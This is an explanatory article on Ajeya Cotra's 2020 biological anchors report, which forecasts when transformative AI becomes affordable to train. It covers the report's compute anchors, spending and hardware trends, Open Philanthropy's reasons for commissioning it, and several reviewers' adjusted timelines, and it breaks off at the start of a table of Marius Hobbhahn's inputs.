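# How the 2020 biological anchors report influenced AI risk strategy and forecasting

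## What the 2020 report claimed and how it reached a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) forecast when AI might change the world economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this and when a developer could afford it. Her central date was about 2050.

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) that wanted a working date to help it choose among causes. She posted the draft on the discussion forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. The draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, and probably few people have read all of it. But by mid-2022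 the research group Epoch AI thought it likely that the report had had a major influence on many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Much of the later argument is about particular inputs to the report's calculation.

### What Cotra was forecasting

Cotra forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which she defines as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She measures that impact as a tenfold rise in the speed of economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. With TAI, Cotra explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, it would double every two and a half years. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* gives the same threshold as growth in gross world product of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. The definition is a little broader than artificial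 general intelligence, a program that matches humans at everything they can do, because a system with some gaps could still speed up growth tenfold.

An effect on growth is hard to forecast directly, so Cotra used a proxy. She asked when developers could afford the computation to train a single model general enough that many copies of it, working across the economy, would bring about the change. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, over a very large number of examples or attempts. The proxy could give a date that is too late, because several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone can afford the single large one. The date could also be too early if developers can afford the computation but still lack the data and simulated environments to train on.

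The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. The largest training run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. It produced AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft.

The model has two halves. One is the training requirement: the training compute TAI would need if someone had to build it with the algorithms of 2020. The other is affordability, which depends on how much a developer will spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how fast better algorithms bring the requirement down. That last factor is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. TAI becomes affordable in the first year in which

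spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020.

Multiplying both sides by the algorithmic gain turns the left-hand side into what forecasters call effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. A developer in 2035 with algorithms a hundred times more efficient than those of 2020 gets a hundred times the effective compute from the same chips. This version of the condition is equivalent to the original, and later models often use it.

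### Six ways to guess the requirement

Nobody has trained a TAI system, so there is no record of how much compute it takes. Cotra instead looked at the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence, and at the process that produced it. Her anchors are biological quantities used to guess how much training compute TAI would need.

All the anchors depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it at around 10^15 FLOP per second, uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The central figure comes from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, with each firing doing work worth perhaps one to ten FLOP. Cotra then supposed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for every second's worth of human experience, because human engineering tends to be less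 efficient than nature's, as a comparison of cameras with eyes suggests. This is partly offset because the model could be somewhat less capable than a person and still transform the economy.

Forecasters in the 1990s often dated human-level AI to the year when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. Cotra also accounted for the computation needed to find the right program to run on it, and each of the six anchors is a guess at that amount.

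The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a person's brain performs between infancy and productive adulthood. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it by a factor of about a thousand, partly because machine learning systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. The evolution anchor starts from the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second), over 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP.

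Three neural network anchors sit between these extremes. For these, Cotra assumed a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, gave it the usual number of parameters for a neural network of that size (about 3×10^14), and extrapolated from existing systems how much data it would take to train. The three anchors differ only in the training horizon, explained below. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but cuts the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might do the same.

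| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time of requirement | Lowest requirement by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 35% with long horizon | 3 years | 3×10^29 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 3×10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 3×10^31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 35% with short horizon | 2 years | 10^34 |
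| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 10^36 |

Cotra gave the neural network anchors a combined 65 percent of the weight. The six anchors add up to 90 percent, and she reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are too low, meaning that 2020 algorithms would need more computation than even the evolution anchor implies.

Cotra also trimmed the low end of the distributions. If 10^23 FLOP were enough for TAI, some company would presumably have built it already for the price of AlphaStar. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 to about zero, and reduced the probability of higher requirements by an amount that shrank to zero by 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability, raising its median from 10^27 to the 10^28 shown in the table. It removed about 10 percent from the short-horizon anchor and very little from the rest.

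The weights are judgement calls, as Cotra acknowledged to Filan, and most of the criticism she had received by then was about them. She said that giving all six anchors equal weight left the median about the same but considerably changed the probabilities for the next five or ten years.

### The training horizon

The short, medium and long neural network anchors differ in how long a model must act before it gets one useful learning signal. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length. A language model that predicts the next word gets a signal after each word, so its horizon is about a second. A StarCraft player that learns only from whether it won has a horizon of one game, perhaps ten minutes. Someone who works on a hard mathematics problem for an hour and then looks up the answer has a horizon of an hour. Natural selection has a much longer horizon, because its signal is whether an animal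 reproduced, and one data point takes a good part of a lifetime.

The horizon matters because the model has to run for the whole of it to collect a single data point. Cotra's formula for the neural network anchors is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of data points. Cotra took K and α from trends in existing machine learning, with central values of about 1,700 and 0.8.

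Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She guessed that it would need a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second, and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives 3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8, or about 2×10^25 FLOP. At an optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost about $200 million.

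With brain-scale values and a horizon of about nine hours, the same formula gives roughly 2×10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median for that case is lower, about 3×10^34, because she used probability distributions for the terms rather than multiplying their central values.

The short-horizon anchor covers horizons from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long one from 12 days to 32 years. Horizons in each band are a thousand times longer than in the one before. Because the total requirement is proportional to the horizon length H, each step raises it by three orders of magnitude or slightly more.

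Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. It may be long because TAI would probably need to learn new skills efficiently, an ability that evolution shaped over whole generations. It may be short if long tasks break down into short steps, or if skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. People she talked to disagreed about the horizon, which explained much of the difference between their timelines.

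### When a developer could pay

The affordability half of the model uses three trends. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar explains Cotra's reasoning for each and compares her figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

Cotra expected spending on the most expensive training run to double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025. After that she expected it to double roughly every two years, reaching about $100 billion in 2040. She based the 2040 figure on what large technology companies could raise. The biggest held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, had market values around ten times that, and might borrow against those values for a project this lucrative. After paying for salaries, data and smaller experiments, a company would have about $100 billion left for the final run. She capped spending at 1 percent of the output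 of the largest national economy, with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in mind.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, which was faster than recent progress but slower than the longer historical record. She considered the hardware forecast fairly solid to about 2040 and unclear after that, and she described it as the number in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

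Cotra said she gave algorithmic progress less attention than any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. Cotra reasoned that progress toward something as broad as TAI would be slower than progress on a single benchmark that researchers can optimise for directly, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Hadshar cites a December 2022 estimate by Epoch AI that the historical halving time was about nine months.

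### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest single weight, so it makes a good example. In 2025 a developer spends $1 billion on a training run. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the price of compute has halved twice since then, so a dollar buys 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025 and the developer can afford 4×10^26. The requirement was 3×10^34 FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years, so by 2025 it is about 5×10^33. That is about 13 million times what the developer can afford, a gap of a little under 24 doublings.

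Effective compute grows by 1.4 doublings a year, or about 2.6-fold. Spending contributes 0.5 doublings, hardware 0.4 and algorithms 0.5. If none of these trends slowed, the gap would close around the start of 2042.

Two limits push the date back a little. Cotra assumed that algorithms could cut this requirement by three orders of magnitude at most. At one halving every two years, the requirement reaches that floor, 3×10^31, in about 2040. Spending reaches its limit, 1 percent of US output, in about 2042. US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, and with the 3 percent annual growth Cotra assumed, 1 percent of it is a little over $400 billion by then.

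| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4×10^17 | 4×10^26 | 5×10^33 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6×10^18 | 9×10^27 | 9×10^32 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6×10^18 | 2×10^29 | 1.7×10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6×10^19 | 5×10^30 | 3×10^31 |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 8×10^19 | 3.3×10^31 | 3×10^31 |

Affordable compute passes the requirement between 2043 and 2044. In the table, spending doubles exactly every two years, which puts it above Cotra's round figure of $100 billion for 2040. Starting from $100 billion in that year instead gives almost the same date, around the beginning of 2044. This simple version treats each limit as a sudden stop, and a smoother slowdown would shift the date somewhat.

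The medium-horizon distribution has a median of 3×10^34 FLOP, so if that anchor were right, TAI would have an even chance of being affordable by roughly 2044. The same arithmetic gives about 2036 for the short-horizon median and the early 2060s for the long-horizon median. These two medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, but their dates are less than thirty years apart because the inputs grow exponentially for much of that time.

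### The headline numbers and Cotra's caveats

Cotra's full calculation does this for the whole range of possible requirements and weights the results. The combined distribution over requirements spans about 22 orders of magnitude. With her best-guess inputs, the probability that the compute for TAI is affordable is about 8 percent by 2030, 46 or 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The probability rises by nearly forty points in the twenty years before 2050 but only about thirty in the fifty years after, because by mid-century spending can grow only as fast as the economy and most of the algorithmic improvement Cotra allowed for has already happened.

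The curve passes 50 percent in 2052, according to Epoch AI. Cotra gave her median as 2050, a round number that would not suggest too much precision.

Among the nearer dates, 2036 mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, had written in 2016 that TAI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and Cotra's work was partly a check on that claim. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary for lay readers, gave the report's probability of TAI as more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100.

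In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that there might well be errors. She had written most of the text before July 2020 and had not yet incorporated all the feedback since. The conclusions were her own and did not represent the institutional view of Open Philanthropy or the views of Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (later the chief executive of Anthropic), the two technical advisers whose discussions with her had started the project. She shared the report as a folder of Google documents, with a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own assumptions, rather than publishing it officially. She also asked people not to share the key charts on Facebook or Twitter.

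She also thought the model probably overstated the chance of TAI in the near term, since affordable compute does not remove obstacles such as regulation. She expected that it probably understated the chance more than fifty years out, because by then researchers would likely have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

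## What Open Philanthropy wanted to know before 2020

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, more than four years before Cotra's draft. The decision relied partly on a forecast that outsiders had little means of checking. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10 percent chance of TAI within 20 years. He called this figure moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. He wrote that AI risk would probably still have been a focus area without the 10 percent estimate, but that the estimate was important to ranking the cause as high as the organisation planned to.

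Karnofsky used the 20-year window to compare AI with other developments that might change the world soon. He considered very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and large advances in biology, among others, and thought few of them were much more likely than TAI over the same period. The main exception was pandemics, which Open Philanthropy already worked on.

Karnofsky's 2016 definition of TAI was looser than the tenfold rise in growth that Cotra later used. It covered AI that would bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his examples was AI that could do the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages, at roughly human cost. So a finding by Cotra of a 10 percent chance of her more demanding event would support Karnofsky's claim, but a somewhat lower probability would not have refuted it.

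### A judgement built on conversations

Karnofsky thought there was no solid basis for estimating when TAI would come. He drew on a long series of discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three fairly junior machine learning researchers who were advisers and close friends. He admitted that they were not a representative sample of the field. Together with three other early-career researchers, they drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI researchers had not yet reproduced.

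A long and varied list of problems would have suggested that TAI was far off. The list they produced was not clearly long, many of the problems seemed like they might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The combined guesses of the six suggested at least a 10 percent chance of TAI within 20 years.

Karnofsky had argued against "Pascal's mugging", the mistake of acting on a huge but far-fetched payoff just because nobody can prove that its probability is tiny. He thought this case was different because he would have given a lower probability if the investigation had found a longer list of problems, or if computers had clearly been several decades away from matching the brain's raw processing power. For comparison, he put the chance of meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive in the same 20 years at 5 percent or less.

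This defence is reasonable, but readers had to take most of it on trust. Karnofsky conceded that he could not hope to be very convincing because so much of his evidence came from undocumented conversations. His personal opinion also carried unusual weight. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) explained that Open Philanthropy deliberately relied on the judgement of individual leaders, and that Karnofsky's change from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in its taking up AI risk.

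By 2021 he was describing that situation as unhealthy. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that Open Philanthropy had been making very large decisions about money and talent based on informal conversations, whiteboard sketches and stray Google documents. Sceptics had nothing to read and criticise. Open Philanthropy therefore started a project called worldview investigations, in which staff wrote up the most important parts of the case at length. Cotra's report came out of this project.

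### The forecasts already in print

In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that existing AI forecasts showed very little. The survey he considered most useful was a 2014 poll of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Chance that such machines exist | Median answer | Mean answer |
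|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The median answer for even odds was the same year that Cotra later gave for TAI. But Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He also worried that they were extrapolating from past progress without allowing for the growing amount of money and number of people in the field. Muehlhauser noticed that the typical published forecast had moved about one year later with each passing year, always staying 10 to 50 years away. He thought that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to choose a date in that range because anything sooner seems to need a clear path and anything later seems overconfident.

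The main alternative to surveys was the hardware forecast, an older method that dated human-level AI by the price of a computer as powerful as the human brain. Open Philanthropy's researchers associated it with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2009 Moravec expected such a computer to cost $1,000 in 20 to 30 years. But another calculation in his style implied that by 2015 a brain's worth of computing already cost about $3 an hour, and nobody had human-level AI.

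Muehlhauser put very little weight on this method. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Some forecasters added an allowance for the difficulty of software, but every allowance he had seen seemed to be based on gut feeling. He also saw little support for the method in the rough agreement between hardware forecasts and expert surveys, since many of the experts had probably read Moravec and Kurzweil.

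He also found that forecasters rarely gave enough detail for anyone to locate a disagreement. When he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their predicted date seldom changed, so he suspected that the date had not come from the reasons they gave. His own 70 percent interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years.

Cotra thought most people should have been about this uncertain, but she saw two camps. As she told Filan, people in one camp followed the hardware argument and said that a brain-sized computer was now affordable, so human-level AI might come any day. People in the other thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not produce human-level AI, and that such AI was perhaps 70 years away.

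Some survey evidence suggests that many experts expected a long wait. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed 193 fellows of a leading society of AI researchers. He found that 67 percent expected AI far beyond human intellect to arrive eventually, but in more than 25 years. That answer could mean 30 years or 70, so it does not establish how far apart the camps were.

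Cotra wanted her report to justify a distribution over AI timelines with a single broad peak. Training a brain-sized model could cost far more than running one, which would rule out imminent arrival as the main expectation, but training could still become affordable within a few decades.

### Shorter timelines in private

Some people close to Open Philanthropy already held views between those two camps, though little of this was public at the time. Much of the evidence emerged in December 2025, in replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the organisation's forecasts, had asked whether anyone with influence over its funding had expected AI much sooner than Cotra did.

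The philosopher Toby Ord replied with the results of a 2017 exercise in which he had asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to draw curves showing their probability of artificial general intelligence by each year. None of them saw the others' curves. Their eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these was 2034, 17 years after the exercise.

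Ord was looking at the recorded curves, which are stronger evidence than a memory of what people used to think. But the curves came from eight people at one institute, who were not the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's grants. Artificial general intelligence is also a slightly different target from TAI, but the 16-year gap from Cotra's 2050 is too large for definitions alone to explain, particularly as general intelligence is, if anything, harder to reach.

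There are only recollections of what people in Open Philanthropy's own circle expected. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people being alarmed about timelines in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that powerful AI might be five years away. He recalled that many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report.

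A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was worth getting into but not that it was dangerous. This is thin evidence, since the commenter was recalling the talk seven years later and the speakers are unnamed, but it suggests one reason why Open Philanthropy's published views before 2020 might look more relaxed than its private ones.

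### The threshold for a decision

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether TAI had a substantial chance of arriving soon. Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold was whether there was a compelling case for a "tens of percent" chance of TAI within the next 10 to 20 years. She then said the organisation suspected the chance was at least 10 percent by 2036, the end of the window in Karnofsky's post, so the threshold was not sharp. She also called the exact year a little arbitrary.

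A good case that TAI might arrive within 15 years would lead Open Philanthropy to put more money into AI compared with other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and more into existential risks compared with its other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because there would be a fair chance that staff already knew which institutions would build TAI and what kinds of neural network they would use. Research, advocacy and strategy could then address those institutions and methods directly.

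Cotra distinguished this from a forecast based on ignorance. Someone with no idea when TAI will arrive might also give it a 20 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. But that estimate gives no information about who will build it or how, and it is unlikely to persuade skeptics. Open Philanthropy wanted an argument it could use for planning and show to the people it hoped to recruit.

Filan asked what would have happened if TAI could only plausibly have been 40 to 80 years away. Cotra expected that this would have changed the organisation's work more than the result she reached. The longer timeline would have favoured broad programmes that take a long time to produce results, such as work with high school students, slow efforts to influence political parties, and education in rationality and effective altruism (the movement for using evidence to do the most good) that might need a generation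 to have an effect. Staff would have talked much less about AI, even if a good outcome from AI remained one of their goals, because they would have had fewer specific things to ask for. They would have wanted to reach people whose children might become AI researchers 25 or 30 years later, rather than concentrating on the machine learning researchers and doctoral students of 2021.

While Cotra worked on the report, Open Philanthropy was already acting on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. Its plans would have changed substantially only if the report had found no good case for that possibility. The median mattered less to this decision than its later fame suggests. Moving it from 2050 to 2045 or 2060 would have made little difference as long as the chance of transformative AI by 2036 stayed above the threshold.

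In the 2025 discussion, a commenter who had overseen the organisation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, gave a similar account. He said a 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 had seemed more than enough to justify urgent action, and recalled spending significant time on what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He was defending his own record, but his account fits what he published in 2016 and what Cotra told Filan in 2021, before her median had become embarrassing.

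### Two companion reports

Cotra's report was one of several in which staff tried to put Open Philanthropy's assumptions in writing. In a 2024 list of staff writings, Open Philanthropy grouped it with four others under the heading of AI timelines. It also noted there that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagreed.

Carlsmith published the estimate of the human brain's computing power that Cotra drew on in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), ten days before she posted her draft. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP per second is needed at under 10 percent. The project grew out of arguments that Amodei had suggested.

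Carlsmith's figure also shows that the older hardware forecasts were wrong to leave out training. A $10,000 graphics processor of the time could perform up to 10^14 FLOP per second, so ten of them, for about $100,000, would supply a brain's worth of computing. By the Moravec and Kurzweil method, human-level AI should have been close. But the $100,000 doesn't cover training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so forecasters can use its cost to quantify the software problem that Muehlhauser had seen people guess at.

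Tom Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, took a different route in 2021 and ignored how good AI systems were. Davidson asked what someone should expect who knew only how long researchers had been trying to build artificial general intelligence, how fast their resources were growing, and that they had not yet succeeded. The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and lowers the estimate of that chance after every failure. In its simplest form, the probability of success within the next n years is

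n ÷ (n + f + X − 1),

where f is the number of years that have already failed and the chance in the very first year was 1 in X. Laplace's own rule sets X at 2. With 64 failed years since the field began in 1956 and 16 years to go until 2036, this gives 16/81, or about 20 percent. Davidson rejected that answer because it assumes that researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year. From the record of other ambitious technologies, Davidson chose a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4 percent.

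Davidson's estimate rose when he allowed for the rapid growth in computing power and the number of AI researchers. His overall figure was about 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100. The 8 percent figure is slightly below Karnofsky's 10 percent, but Davidson was forecasting a more demanding milestone and had left out all evidence about recent progress. Someone impressed by that progress could adjust the 8 percent upward.

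## Reviews by readers who accepted the framework, 2020 to 2022

People arguing about AI timelines soon began measuring their own views against Cotra's report. Many of those who disagreed with her date kept her framework and changed the inputs, which her public spreadsheet made easy. Their dates ranged from well before 2050 to close to it. Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040 in August 2022, before most of the detailed reviews were public.

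### Kokotajlo's endorsement

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected TAI much sooner than Cotra did, was perhaps her most enthusiastic reader. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called the report the best thing ever written on AI timelines and said that all discussion of them should begin with its framework. He compared it to a real climate model, and compared other ways of predicting when TAI would arrive to extending a graph of past temperatures, listing things that might push the temperature up or down, or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials.

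Kokotajlo also thought the framework assumed very little. Someone who believes that data will limit AI more than computation will can still use it, by setting the 2020 requirement very high and replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with a guess at how fast data collection will improve. He therefore thought it was a mistake to average Cotra's date with one from another method, such as extrapolating economic growth, and that people should instead adjust her model until it covered whatever they thought was missing.

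The climate comparison makes the report look more testable than it was. Climate scientists can run a model over past decades and check it against measured temperatures, but forecasters in 2020 had no record of what TAI takes to train. Two people could accept the report's whole structure and still get dates decades apart.

Kokotajlo's median was about 2032 in early 2021. He later recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and getting something like 2030. By his account, changing only the training requirement was enough to get that result.

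Even odds in 2030 would take a very large change to Cotra's estimate of the training requirement. On her trends, a developer in 2030 can afford about 9×10^27 FLOP for one run, and better algorithms have by then cut the requirement by a factor of 10 to 30. The median requirement in 2020 terms therefore has to be between about 10^29 and 3×10^29 FLOP. Cotra's combined distribution was centred near 3×10^34, about five orders of magnitude higher. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with Cotra, Kokotajlo still named the size of the requirement as their main disagreement. He put the gap at a few orders of magnitude, but Cotra had lowered her own estimate by then.

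The other inputs matter more to readers who accept Cotra's compute requirement. Hadshar calculated that using the tournament forecasters' figures for spending, hardware and algorithms would move the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2090.

Yudkowsky, who rejected the method, later objected that if the same model could produce either 2030 or 2050, people were probably choosing a date first and then looking for parameters that produced it. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that intuition is central to using it.

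### What could change Cotra's mind

When Ajeya Cotra took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2021, Kokotajlo asked whether it would matter much if he persuaded everyone to shift their timelines from 2050 to 2032. She thought it would, since it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. Staff there were already trying projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines. She also thought many people early in their careers should change their plans substantially if they came to believe the earlier date.

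Cotra expected some disagreements to be easy to settle because they were about facts. If a reader had researched hardware and found a better figure for its progress, she would often adopt it. She would be more cautious about changing the model's structure, such as by replacing her guess about future spending with a model of how revenue from early AI systems pays for more research. One simplification that makes the forecast date too late may offset another that makes it too early, so correcting only one could make the forecast worse.

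Judgement calls, such as how much weight to give each anchor, were the hardest to settle. Cotra thought they caused most large and lasting disagreements about timelines, including hers with Kokotajlo. She believed he thought she gave too much weight to long training horizons. He might also think she relied too much on an argument about markets: if TAI needed only a little more computation than existing systems used, those systems should already be earning more money. Kokotajlo mostly agreed with this description. He gave the market argument some weight, but thought the recent successes of deep learning and heavy corporate investment roughly cancelled it out.

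Kokotajlo also asked Cotra to suppose that someone had built TAI in 2025 and to explain what she had got wrong. She guessed that a horizon of about one word and a model of about 10 trillion parameters would have been enough, compared with the 300 trillion parameters in her central case. The system would probably be a scaled-up language or code model, perhaps combined with simple planning or search. A coding model might then quickly train more powerful successors. A year and a half later, a similar idea became her main reason for expecting TAI sooner.

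### Shah's adjustments

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the report in his newsletter on alignment research in October 2020, less than four weeks after its release. He entered his own values in the spreadsheet and, with a few modifications, adopted the result as his personal timeline, which had a median of about 2055. He said quantitative models rarely persuaded him enough that he would only slightly edit their output.

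Shah dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that researchers would build a model with so few parameters, or that the usual relation between parameters and data would hold if they did. He also moved weight toward shorter horizons, giving the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors 30, 40 and 10 percent, compared with Cotra's 20, 30 and 15 percent. He reasoned that even if a scientist needs a year to produce the equivalent of one data point, a year of 40-hour weeks is only about 2,000 hours, or 7 million seconds. Shah considered this a very conservative overestimate, and it is still near the bottom of the long band, which runs from 1 million to 1 billion seconds.

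These changes bring the date forward, but Shah also expected less spending. If the final training run made up a tenth of the project's cost, a $1 billion run in 2025 implied a total of about $10 billion. That would take about 10 percent of Google's $26 billion annual research and development budget for four years, which Shah found remarkably high for something only five years away.

Shah also thought Cotra had left out some sources of delay. Developers would have to make a transformative system reliable and aligned (dependably doing what they intend) before they could profit from it, and public opposition might slow its use. A reader replied that a trading firm could profit from an unreliable system by limiting how much money it controlled. Shah doubted that algorithmic trading would ever have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. This extra delay alone would have led him to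 move Cotra's median to 2055 or 2060. He ended up near her date partly because his changes offset each other.

### How to combine the anchors

Several summaries of the report existed by February 2022, when Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explained it to a wider readership. Detailed reviews took much longer to become public. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, wrote his in April 2020, five months before Cotra posted the draft, presumably as part of the organisation's internal review. It appeared in a public folder of reviews only in September 2022.

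Roodman's main criticism was that Cotra averaged frameworks that contradicted one another. He pointed out that all the anchors are supposed to measure the same quantity, the computation needed for TAI. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability curves and rescale the result, but Cotra took a weighted average.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10^30 FLOP and another at 10^40, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging the curves gives two humps with little probability between them. Multiplying the curves gives a single narrow peak at 10^35, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude. Each anchor makes 10^35 unlikely, but the product of their probabilities is highest there.

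Other forum readers answered that multiplication is the wrong operation because the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are competing guesses about which route to TAI will work first, and they cannot both be right. Someone unsure whether a friend will arrive at noon or midnight should not conclude that the friend will arrive at 6 p.m. This reply seems correct as a matter of probability, and it fits the way Cotra used her weights.

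But Roodman mainly wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, rather than to use a different formula. He suggested a single model with two levels of training. The inner level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal's learning as it matures. The outer level is the search for a good design, which AI researchers do by experiment and evolution did by natural selection. This model could make the forecast date earlier or later, depending on how much searching researchers still had to do.

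Jennifer Lin's external review followed in October 2022. Its technical section drew on recent mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, which Lin explained in a companion piece. One reader called the review incredible and asked whether anyone had posted it separately on the main forums, since many people might learn from it.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questioned whether the evolution anchor is a safe upper limit. Cotra assumed that running the model would use nearly all the training compute and that simulating its environment would use very little. That is reasonable for a model that learns from text, images or code. But repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, so the total could exceed 10^41 FLOP. This objection implies later dates, but only for people who give the evolution anchor much weight.

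### Hobbhahn's shorter timeline

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, changed more of the inputs than any of the other reviewers. He called Cotra's 2020 report the canonical model of AI timelines, and said he had listed his disagreements before finding out whether they shortened or lengthened his timeline. He had meant to enter the essay for a prize that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's charitable arm announced in September 2022, but FTX collapsed that November.

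He gave three sets of inputs: a best guess, an aggressive version, and a personal view that allowed for wars, pandemics and other events outside the model.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Best guess | Aggressive | Personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of requirement (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
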